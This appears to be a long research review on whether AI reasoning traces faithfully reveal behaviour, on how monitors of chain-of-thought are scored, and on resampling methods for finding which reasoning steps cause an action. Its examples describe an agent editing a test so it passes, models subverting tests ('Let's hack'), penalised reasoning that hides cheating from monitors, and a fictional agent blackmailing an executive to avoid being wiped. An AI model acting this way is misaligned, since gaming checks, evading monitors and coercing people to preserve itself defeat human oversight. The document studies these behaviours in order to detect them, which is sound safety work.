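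The main experiment tested 15 models from six developers on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least five points, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small thinking budget, on two pairs (0.04%).

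This is the same Claude model that mentioned only a quarter of the hints it used. The two results are compatible because the rates have different denominators. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, and on most pairs the model may have had no strong bias to report. The 0.04% rate is reassuring about simple comparisons, but it doesn't measure how often the model would disclose a bias it had.

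Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the names may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may lead it to a different answer without any after-the-fact justification. They consider this less likely because models sometimes kept their facts fixed for one wording and altered them for the other, for example by giving the same film different release dates. The leaning was also partly detectable in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began. When they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified, so some of the original flags were probably noise.

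### Correct answers with invalid derivations

Written reasoning can also be logically invalid. On hard mathematics problems, Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models reached the correct answer through a step that did not follow and presented the result as proven. In a separate run, the same models classified that step as illogical. A reader who knows the answer is correct could easily miss such a step.

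Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using synthetic school-level word problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on valid derivations with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer problems. Within the training range, nearly all correct answers came with valid derivations. On the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations, the model answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid derivations. More than half of the invalid derivations passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step did not use the quantities it should have.

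Such an error can be slight. In one of their example problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the correct total, but the checker rejects it. Some of the invalid derivations may be slips of this kind. Others may reach the right answer by luck, since the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only 23 answers are possible, and zero is common enough that always answering it would be right on about 15% of problems.

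Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on derivations that belonged to different problems. These models never produced a valid derivation, yet they answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. That average depends heavily on short problems, and accuracy was only 20% on problems with 15 operations. A model trained on lightly scrambled derivations did as well as the original model even on the hardest problems, and it also never produced a valid derivation. Text can therefore help a model reach an answer even when it isn't a readable argument for that answer.

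Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure faithfulness, and written reasoning can be invalid without being unfaithful. A model may reason correctly internally but write the reasoning down badly, or it may write a flawless derivation after it has settled on the answer. The 31.6% figure also does not estimate the rate for commercial systems, which are much larger and learn from ordinary text. The decline outside the training range is more worrying, because investigators are often called in when a model behaves oddly in an unfamiliar situation.

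In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated when nine open models settled on an answer by decoding their activations after each reasoning step. They treated a model as committed once the decoded probability of the correct answer passed 30%, and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, though agreement ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and the set of problems. In 58% of the mismatches, the estimate from the activations had stopped changing while the written deliberation continued. Replacing the text of such steps hardly affected final accuracy.

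The decoding is only a proxy, and checking an answer the model already favours may be useful even if the check changes nothing. But the finding is a reason not to assume that the model made its decisions in the order the trace presents them. In the leap-year case, the model wrote "The expected value looks outdated" before making the edit, but it may already have decided on the edit by then.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

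An investigator often doesn't need the written reasoning to be faithful. The agent in the leap-year case wrote that it would update the expected value, so a reader could predict the edit even if the agent's stated reason was false. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that reasoning can be useful evidence for a monitor (the person or model that reads it) without explaining how the model reached its answer.

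Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour. The property has to be specific, because a trace may reveal one thing about a run and conceal another. Guan and colleagues, whose set of tests OpenAI and many academic groups now use, divide the tests into three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt or the environment, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
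- In a process test, the model solves a task with few valid routes, such as a problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- In an outcome-property test, a grader labels the model's actions or output independently, for example as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution, and the monitor has to predict the label.

In the leap-year case, an intervention test would cover whether the demand for a passing test suite influenced the agent. A process test would cover whether the agent had already worked out the number of days when it started editing, and an outcome-property test would cover whether it cheated. A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another.

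Researchers usually repeat each test with a monitor that sees only the reasoning, one that sees only the actions and outputs, and one that sees everything. The comparison matters because a monitor that sees the actions may not need the reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model that was learning to pass software tests. GPT-4o caught far more attempts to subvert the tests when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. The reasoning model often stated its plan outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

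### Scoring the monitor

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the runs in which a hint influenced the answer, and correctly leaves 90% of the other runs unflagged. Its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity 0.9. The usual score multiplies them:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Multiplying sensitivity by specificity prevents a monitor from scoring well by giving the same verdict every time. A monitor that always flags has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it scores 0.

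Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, report this product under the name g-mean², as does OpenAI. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, use its square root, the g-mean, so readers need to check which one a paper means:

| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Product (g-mean²) | Square root (g-mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
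| Always flags | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never flags | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags at random, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Neither version accounts for how common the behaviour is. When the behaviour is rare, most of a high-scoring monitor's flags can be false alarms, as they were for the scanner that searched 1,000 transcripts. Scores also depend on which model does the monitoring. Xiong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and OpenAI used the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so their figures are not comparable.

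Intervention tests need a further correction, because some runs would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks C in 30% of runs without the hint and in 50% with it. Of every 100 hinted runs, 50 end in C, but about 30 might have done so regardless. Only the extra 20 can safely be put down to the hint, which is 40% of the runs that ended in C. If p₀ is the rate without the hint and p₁ the rate with it, this minimum share R is:

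R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.40

If the reasoning names the hint as an influence in 10% of the hinted runs that ended in C, it falls well short of the 40% it should reach at the least. Dividing one by the other, with a ceiling of 1, gives the corrected score:

min(1, 0.10 / 0.40) = 0.25

Without the correction, the investigator would expect a mention in all 50 runs and would blame the model for omissions in runs that the hint may not have affected. The corrected score errs in the model's favour. As Bürger and colleagues explain, the hint may also have influenced some of the 30 runs that could have ended in C without it, so the true share may exceed R. The investigator cannot tell from the calculation which runs the hint changed, and so can use it to judge a set of chains but not any single chain.

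Bürger and colleagues leave specificity out of their score because a comparison of this kind usually cannot prove that a factor played no part in a run. They acknowledge that a model that named every possible factor in every chain of thought would therefore score perfectly.

### The dispute over necessary reasoning

Critics of the planted-hint results point out that a model can use a hint by copying the suggested letter without reasoning about it, so the hint need not appear in the text. The results might be different for a task that the model cannot do without writing out intermediate steps, because the model would have to write those steps down to use them. Anthropic itself raised this possibility, noting that its questions had not been hard enough to require the chain of thought.

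Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) generalised the point in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons's team argues that earlier failures occurred where the model could answer without reasoning, so the written reasoning was a justification added afterwards, and that reasoning becomes monitorable once the task requires it. The team's experiments used tasks that required reasoning, and monitoring was perfect or close to it. Van Deventer and colleagues cite 2025 work by Von Arx and Deng of METR as evidence that monitoring the reasoning is highly informative in practice.

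Hint tests are rightly criticised because models can use a hint without reasoning. Bürger and colleagues found that Qwen3 models chose the hinted option much more often when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. Making the question harder does not solve this problem, because the hint still makes it easy to answer. For the same reason, although Anthropic and Xiong and colleagues both found less disclosure on harder tasks, this is not evidence against Emmons and colleagues.

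Bürger and colleagues tested the general claim on tasks where the reasoning was necessary. They used three hard classification problems with many possible answers: diagnosing thyroid conditions, diagnosing other illnesses from an interview, and guessing an Olympic athlete's sport from a short profile. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model's probability of giving the correct answer directly was below 1%. Then they removed one fact at a time from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the correct answer with and without it. They kept only facts that raised that rate by more than eight percentage points. They estimated the rates from 1,000 chains in each condition and drew a separate batch for scoring, because selecting and scoring cases on the same chains would have biased the result.

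By the correction formula above, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers on the thyroid task, and a field in the record called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. A judge model looked for chains that used either fact rather than just repeating it with the rest of the record, and found almost none. The judge agreed with human labels about 93% to 95% of the time. The researchers also checked random samples of the apparent omissions by hand and found no errors.

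The facts might still have affected the answer directly, after the reasoning was written. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took chains that the model had written without the fact, found the earliest point at which it had settled on an answer, and added the fact to the prompt while holding the existing reasoning fixed. The answer changed by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence seems to have passed through the reasoning. Adding the patient's sex to the prompt changed what the model wrote, but the model did not write that sex was the reason. A reader of one chain would have little chance of noticing the influence, though comparing many chains with and without the fact might reveal it.

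This is good evidence against the claim that necessary reasoning is always monitorable. It is weaker evidence against a narrower version, and Bürger and colleagues propose one. They distinguish four levels, each stricter than the last:

- The model may be able to answer without the reasoning.
- It needs the reasoning to reach the answer.
- It needs the reasoning to process the particular factor that the monitor is looking for.
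- Processing that factor takes a run of consecutive steps devoted mainly to it.

The thyroid failures reached the third of these. Emmons and colleagues very likely tested the last. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable there once it runs to enough steps, provided that training has not pushed the model to disguise it. That seems plausible, but nobody has yet established how many steps are needed. The experiments covered only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, partly because they took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

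A reasoning trace is more likely to show a plan than a bias. An agent that has to work out how to get around a restriction will probably need several steps, and those steps are likely to appear in the trace. But a phrase in the instructions can make the agent slightly more willing to edit a test, and this requires no extra steps. So if the leap-year agent's reasoning never mentions the demand for a passing test suite, that is poor evidence that the demand had no effect.

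### Monitorability in late 2026

Written reasoning is weaker evidence in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship, than in the company's earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, states that its monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the system card calls the decrease substantial. OpenAI also concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

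The decrease appeared even in tests that gave the model no reason to hide anything. At most reasoning lengths, a monitor that read only the reasoning and a monitor that saw everything both scored lower on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final replies disclosed more.

Much of the gap arises because GPT-6 Astra writes shorter reasoning chains, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the difference largely disappeared in three environments, including coding tasks with no honest solution, but remained in two others. One of these was the test with patients' opinions, which shows that longer reasoning does not ensure disclosure of every influence: the reasoning was long enough to mention the opinion, but the model presented its answer as independent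 of it.

Some of the reported differences come from the tests themselves. In an environment that tested whether the model obtained a user's consent, OpenAI read the monitor's misses and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for example over which file operation needed confirmation. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than it should have because its honest chains of thought contained abandoned shortcuts that looked suspicious. If OpenAI had not read the runs behind the scores, it could have mistaken both results for differences in how openly the models reason.

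It is uncertain why monitorability fell. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) describes two proposed explanations. The first is that more capable models may make fewer mistakes and so need less text to correct them. The second is that GPT-6 Astra may have a looped architecture, which passes each token through the same layers several times and so allows more computation without writing. The claim that GPT-6 Astra has this architecture is speculation by outsiders.

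Wang and colleagues compared open looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. Giving the same model more loops lowered its scores on some tasks under stress tests, but not on others. The study used small models, and four runs per question are too few to correct reliably for unaffected runs. If a cue has no effect and the model is right half the time, four runs with the cue will still produce more correct answers than four runs without it about 36% of the time.

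The capability explanation fits another of OpenAI's findings. When the company prevented GPT-6 Astra from reasoning, the model could still do many more tasks than its predecessors could. If that trend continues, fewer tasks will require written reasoning, and the argument from necessity will apply to less of what models do. Training data also affects monitorability. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models on different kinds of problem and found that the choice of data mattered more than ability, which had only a weak and inconsistent relationship with monitorability. Most of the improvement in monitorability came in the first 300 of 800 training steps, and the largest early gain came from instruction-following exercises. Training on science questions alone made one of the models less monitorable in some tests.

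A model's reasoning also becomes less reliable as evidence if developers reward or penalise its contents during training. In its 2025 work, OpenAI found that penalising a model for expressing an intention to cheat reduced the cheating somewhat, but the monitor could no longer detect most of what remained. The company advised developers against strong pressure of this kind. It is fairly confident that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was not under significant direct pressure, although outsiders cannot verify this. An investigator should ask the developer whether the reasoning was trained in this way, because reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is weak evidence of good behaviour if the model was trained to produce it.

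Trace length also needs checking, because a scanner that finds no sign of cheating in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning may have searched many chains that were nearly empty. In UK AISI's study, the scanner marked model B5's empty messages as free of the target behaviour. Reporting the share of empty and very short chains beside the result would show how much reasoning there was to search. Customers who use the model through OpenAI's API receive only summaries of its reasoning. The published scores come from monitors that read the raw reasoning, so they do not establish how much a reader of the summaries would catch.

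## Finding which reasoning steps changed the outcome

In hint tests, researchers plant a factor and check whether the reasoning mentions it. An investigator with a puzzling trace usually starts with a hundred or more sentences and doesn't know which of them changed the outcome. Resampling can test them one at a time, including the leap-year agent's remark that the expected value looks outdated.

### Restarting a trace from one sentence

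Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this for each sentence of a trace:

1. Keep everything before the sentence, delete the rest, and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Separate the continuations that begin by restating the deleted sentence from those that begin with something different.
3. Let the model continue 100 times from just after the original sentence, so that every run contains it.
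4. Compare the outcomes of the runs that contain the sentence with the outcomes of those that went a different way.

The runs in step 3 also serve as the restarts for the next sentence, so each sentence costs about 100 runs.

Bogdan and colleagues decide whether two sentences mean the same thing by using an embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the lists match. They count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. That threshold is the median similarity in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different.

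Suppose an investigator restarts the leap-year agent 100 times from just before the remark about the outdated value. In 40 runs the agent makes the same remark in other words. In the other 60 it writes something else, and it repairs the function in 42 of those (70%). When the original remark stays in place, the agent repairs the function in only 40 of 100 runs. In all the remaining runs it edits the test.

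The measure of importance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the distribution of outcomes without the sentence and Q the distribution with it, the divergence is the sum, over all outcomes a, of:

P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

With repair as outcome A and the edit as the only alternative, this gives:

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.6) = 0.392 − 0.208 ≈ 0.18 nats

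A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The measure is zero when the distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q changes the result slightly, to 0.19. Because the measure has no sign, it doesn't show which percentage is higher, so an investigator should report both percentages as well. Without the sorting in step 2, the comparison would have been between 58% and 40%, because 16 of the 40 runs that restated the remark also ended in a repair. The importance would have been only 0.07.

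Chance produces some divergence. With two outcomes and samples of n and m runs, the average value when the sentence has no effect is roughly (1/n + 1/m) / 2, or about 0.013 for samples of 100 and 60. A result of 0.18 is well above that. If only ten continuations had gone a different way, chance would produce about 0.055, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than ten such continuations. The measure also gives little weight to rare outcomes. A sentence that raised the rate of a harmful act from 1% to 5% would score about 0.02, although an investigator might care about it more than anything else in the trace.

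### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied the procedure to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because restarts are uninformative when every run ends the same way. For each problem, they analysed one correct and one incorrect trace. They used a language model to sort the sentences into eight types, such as planning, recalling facts, calculating and expressing uncertainty.

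Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, but they affected the answer less than plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking. An older method gives the reverse ranking. Researchers interrupt the model after each sentence, make it answer at once and see how the answers shift. Calculations then appear most important because the model can't give the right answer until it has done them. But an earlier plan may have made those calculations almost certain.

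In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts from the rule that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits and is on course to answer 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a correct final answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal this increase at all, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

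The other two methods in *Thought Anchors* require access to the model's internals. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much weight each token gives to each earlier one. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights by sentence, excluding the nearest sentences, and looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier ones, which they call receiver heads. The sentences that receive the most attention from these heads are plans, expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut its accuracy from 64% to 28% when the researchers chose receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose other heads from the same layers. Disabling 256 produced no clear difference between the two groups, so receiver heads matter only somewhat more than others.

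The remaining method tests influence by blocking attention, since attention alone does not prove influence. The researchers prevent all later tokens from attending to one sentence, run the original text through the model again and measure how much its predictions for each later sentence change. This produces a map of which sentences depend on which. In the binary problem, the map links the decision to recheck the answer of 20 with the discrepancy between 19 and 20 that the model reports about thirty sentences later, and links that discrepancy with the model's explanation of the mistake. Blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs normally, which may distort the result.

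The three methods agree only loosely. A sentence's receiver-head score has an average correlation of 0.22 with its resampling effect on later sentences, and the attention-blocking map has a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling map. Checks of earlier work receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have little effect on the final answer when resampled. The general pattern that planning and doubt stand out is better supported. It also appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports many planning and self-reflective sentences among those that receiver heads pick out in a smaller Qwen model. For any one trace, though, I would not use a receiver-head score in place of a set of restarts.

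### Deleted ideas that come back

Macar and colleagues note that reasoning models often regenerate important ideas after the sentences expressing them are removed. The leap-year agent might begin its new continuation with something else, then write three sentences later that 366 must be an old figure. Step 2 sorts runs only by their first new sentence, so it would put this run among those without the remark.

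Because a deleted idea can return in new wording, Macar and colleagues remove it repeatedly. After each restart, they search the whole continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, they restart from just before that sentence, and they repeat this until no close match appears. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. If the agent's remark came back twice in new wording and then did not return, its resilience would be 2. Finally, they recalculate importance using only the runs from which the idea has disappeared, and call this measure counterfactual++ importance.

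### The blackmail runs

They developed these measures on a fictional scenario that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads and answers a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their reasoning often contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," which a reader could easily take as the motive.

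Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and ran 100 continuations per sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. All types of sentence seemed about equally important in the ordinary comparison, but differences emerged once the researchers removed ideas completely. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, with a resilience of about 1 to 4 rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. For a behaviour that occurs in half of all runs, that is a shift of two to four percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. Inserting such statements into other traces also had almost no effect.

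The more influential sentences were those in which the model recognised that the affair gave it leverage, and especially those in which it formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat. This result may partly come from the method. The filter keeps only runs in which the plan never reappears after the deletion, and the model is unlikely to threaten Kyle in a run where it never mentions doing so. Selecting runs partly by what happened after the deletion makes plans look more influential than they were when the model first wrote them.

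The finding about self-preservation is harder to dismiss, because the labelling rules counted a plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation rather than planning, which should have raised the self-preservation score. Macar and colleagues still describe it as a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

### Handwritten and sampled insertions

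Investigators can also add a sentence instead of deleting one. If inserting "But is that ethical?" stops the blackmail, doubts of that kind can change the outcome. Earlier researchers, including Lanham and colleagues, wrote the inserted sentences themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with using sentences generated by the model. They sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those that expressed the intended meaning, such as doubt or concern about consequences.

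In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, sentences changed the outcome very little on average if they were handwritten, came from other models, or had been written by the same model in a different context. Sentences sampled at that point in the reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail altogether.

A model processes an inserted token exactly as it processes one it has just generated, so the same words in the same place have the same effect. Inserted sentences can have different effects from generated ones because they may not fit the context as well. In one example, the model was considering how to obtain Kyle's passcode when the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model ignored this and carried on discussing his keycard. In another, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have the passcode, then generated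 "However, that's speculative," dropped the idea and considered writing to the board. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that foreign text triggers error correction, so that the model ignores it or overwrites it.

This weakens the usual inference from inserted errors, because a model that keeps its answer may have noticed that the error didn't belong. Sampled sentences avoid this ambiguity, but they limit the investigator to thoughts the model might have had. Their advantage also varies with the task. On mathematics problems, the model showed no reaction to 32% of sampled sentences in the text immediately after the insertion, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. It probably reacted to most handwritten sentences because a correction to a sum makes sense wherever it comes from.

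### A hint that works by small steps

Restarts can also reveal influences that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues ran the professor version of the hint test on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

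Macar and colleagues then copied the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times and recorded the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually across the whole chain, rather than jumping at one sentence as it would have if that sentence had carried the hint's influence. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly alters which fact the model recalls, how it frames the evidence and whether it reconsiders. The token "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

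The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because every transplanted chain ended in the hinted answer. A chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also raise the rate as it approached its conclusion. Comparing the two kinds of chain would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. The drop in "Wait" doesn't have this problem, since it comes from the full set of chains with and without hints.

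If influence accumulates this way, testing one sentence at a time can miss it. Suppose 30 sentences each raise the rate of an outcome by two percentage points, taking it from 20% to 80%. Near the middle of that range, a two-point step has a score of about 0.0008 nats, far less than chance alone would produce with 100 runs on each side. The investigator would conclude that no sentence mattered, although together they changed the outcome in most runs. Plotting the rate along the whole trace, as in the transplant experiment, guards against this mistake.

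### Hundreds of traces, one restart each

Another way to detect small influences is to use many traces with few restarts per sentence, instead of one trace with many. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé appeared under names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. The researchers used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, and restarted each trace once from every sentence. They then sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups by meaning.

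The effect of a group is the average change in the rate of "yes" answers when one of its sentences appears:

effect = average of [P(yes | text including the sentence) − P(yes | text before it)]

One restart gives only a yes or a no, so a single difference is almost worthless, but the average over many can be informative. Remarks that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate on all eight résumés, by between 1 and 7.5 points. On one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had very little effect, because the model had already settled on no. An investigator who looked only for sentences that tend to accompany an outcome would have ranked it first.

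Many of the smaller effects are probably noise. For example, "Okay, let's see" appeared to lower the rate by 1.6 points on one résumé and raise it by 2.0 on another. "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the rate on four résumés, although it sounds like an objection.

The reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender, but comparing traces revealed a pattern that couldn't be seen in any one of them. Sentences that appeared more often for candidates with Black female names than for those with White male names tended slightly to favour an interview (a correlation of 0.25). In a separate statistical model, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups. That estimate doesn't use restarts, and the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

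Researchers can also group similar sentences across hundreds of traces and treat each trace as a path through the groups. This shows which strategies a model keeps using and where it switches between them. Researchers can use these paths to help choose where to restart a trace, but the paths can't show that a strategy caused the outcome that usually follows it.

### What cheaper attribution measures

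Traces in the mathematics study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so testing every sentence in one trace took about 14,400 runs. If continuations end at roughly the original length, those runs generate about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider that their methods require too much computation for monitoring models as they run, and suggest choosing the restart points more carefully. An investigator could restart at every tenth sentence, then test single sentences only where the outcome rate changes.

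*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that measures how much each sentence in a finished trace influences the later ones. It deletes one sentence, leaves the rest unchanged and has the model calculate how probable each later sentence is. If the average log probability of a later sentence's tokens falls from −0.5 to −0.9, the deleted sentence gets a score of 0.4 for its influence on that sentence. Each deletion takes one forward pass, in which the model processes existing text without writing any. AttriCoT can score sentences in the prompt in the same way.

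| Method | Work for traces of 144 sentences |
|---|---|
| Full resampling, as in *Thought Anchors* | 14,400 continuations per trace |
| Repeated removal, to measure resilience | Further continuations each time the idea returns |
| One restart per sentence across 500 traces | 72,000 continuations for the whole set |
| AttriCoT | 144 forward passes per trace, plus one for each sentence of the prompt |

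Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open models and five sets of questions. They deleted the sentences that it ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the later text fell. On school mathematics, the fall was 3% to 19% greater than with the better version of the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*. Asking a language model to rank sentences by importance did much worse. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, since it scores methods on the same quantity that AttriCoT measures.

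AttriCoT is useful for tracing how the parts of a particular text depend on each other, but investigators need resampling to find out whether the agent would have acted differently. Suppose the leap-year agent wrote "The expected value looks outdated" and then "I'll change 366 to 365." Deleting the first sentence while keeping the second leaves the edit almost certain, so AttriCoT would find that the first sentence had little direct influence on it. Resampling would let the agent write a different second sentence and might find a large effect. AttriCoT also requires the probabilities of a text's tokens, so it can't be used on models whose providers hide the raw reasoning.

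### Causes that restarts miss

Every restart begins with the same prompt. If the prompt makes an outcome nearly certain, the restarts will all end the same way and every sentence will score close to zero. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a model's decision to refuse or comply can already be evident in its early internal representations, which may mean that the request was clear enough to need no thought. The blackmail prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. That instruction was present in every run, so the small effect of written statements about survival doesn't show that the threat of a wipe had a small effect. To measure the effect of the threat, the investigator has to change the prompt.

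A trace may also contain several reasons, each sufficient on its own. If the agent wrote both that the value was outdated and that the test suite had to pass, deleting either remark might change nothing, because the other would still lead to the edit. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle such cases. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found many dispensable steps by corrupting one step at a time and letting the model continue, although it examined only ten questions. A low score means the model could do without the sentence, given the rest of the text.

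Some causes never appear in the reasoning trace. A tendency from training may affect every run without producing a sentence that an investigator could delete. Restarts can reveal its effects if it changes which sentences appear, as in the résumé study, but only when the investigator has another condition to compare, such as a different name.

Wei and colleagues distinguish two senses of faithfulness: whether the written steps contribute to the answer, and whether they represent the model's hidden computation. Restarts and AttriCoT measure only contribution, so a high score also doesn't show that a step represents the hidden computation. In the leap-year case, the remark about the outdated value doubled the rate of edits from 30% to 60%, but this increase is equally consistent with an honest mistake and a convenient excuse.

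## Testing a suspected cause by changing the prompt or the environment

Restarts can't measure the effect of anything in the prompt, such as the threat of a wipe in the blackmail scenario. To measure that, an investigator has to change the prompt or the environment (the files, tools and messages the agent encounters) and run the scenario again from the start.

### Reading first, then intervening

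In *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated four artificial scenarios in which models behaved suspiciously. They formed hypotheses about the cause by reading reasoning traces, then tested them by changing the prompt or environment. A follow-up paper, *Model Incrimination*, applies the same two steps to six scenarios. Nobody knows the true reason for a model's action in these cases, so the researchers rely on agreement between independent experiments. That agreement is weaker evidence if the experiments share a flaw, such as an unrealistic scenario.

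In practice the two steps expand into five:

1. Replace the suspicious material with something harmless and check that the behaviour disappears.
2. Read complete traces, including some from runs where the model behaved differently, and list every reason that could explain the behaviour.
3. For each reason, find an edit that should change the behaviour if that reason is the cause and leave it alone otherwise. Write down the expected rates.
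4. Run the original and edited scenarios many times each.
5. Read traces from the edited runs to check that the model understood the edit as intended. If it didn't, revise the edit and repeat.

Singh and colleagues report that the first version of an edit is rarely right.

Unfaithful reasoning does less damage when an investigator tests the causes a trace suggests than when they take the trace as the explanation. A false reason in the trace wastes one experiment, but an omitted reason is more serious because nobody will test it unless the investigator thinks of it independently. The list of causes to test should therefore include ones that no trace mentions, such as the wording of the instructions.

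### The funding email

In the most detailed case, Kimi K2.5, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, has to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The instructions call for the most compelling pitch possible and add that people rarely review the logs of this automated workflow. The model finds an internal legal review in the company's files showing that 73% of revenue comes from a Myanmar government agency that uses the company's product to track the Rohingya, a persecuted minority.

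The model disclosed these facts in the email in 65% of runs, according to a judge model, Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the others it wrote an ordinary pitch. When Singh and colleagues replaced the review with a harmless one, disclosure fell to 0%. They excluded the runs (under 10%) in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. Another open model, DeepSeek v3.2, never disclosed anything, so these findings about Kimi K2.5 don't hold for language models in general.

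The traces suggested several motives for disclosing: to object to the abuses, to meet a legal duty, to protect the investors and to protect the company. In runs where the model did not disclose, it often reasoned that the review was waiting on executives and that the decision was theirs.

An investigator can turn rival motives into predictions before running anything. For three of the motives, the table might look like this, with the last column empty until the results arrive:

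| Edit | Prediction if the abuses are the main cause | Prediction if legal duty is | Prediction if protecting investors is | Disclosure (originally 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product tracks vehicles, not people | Large fall | Little change | Little change | 35% |
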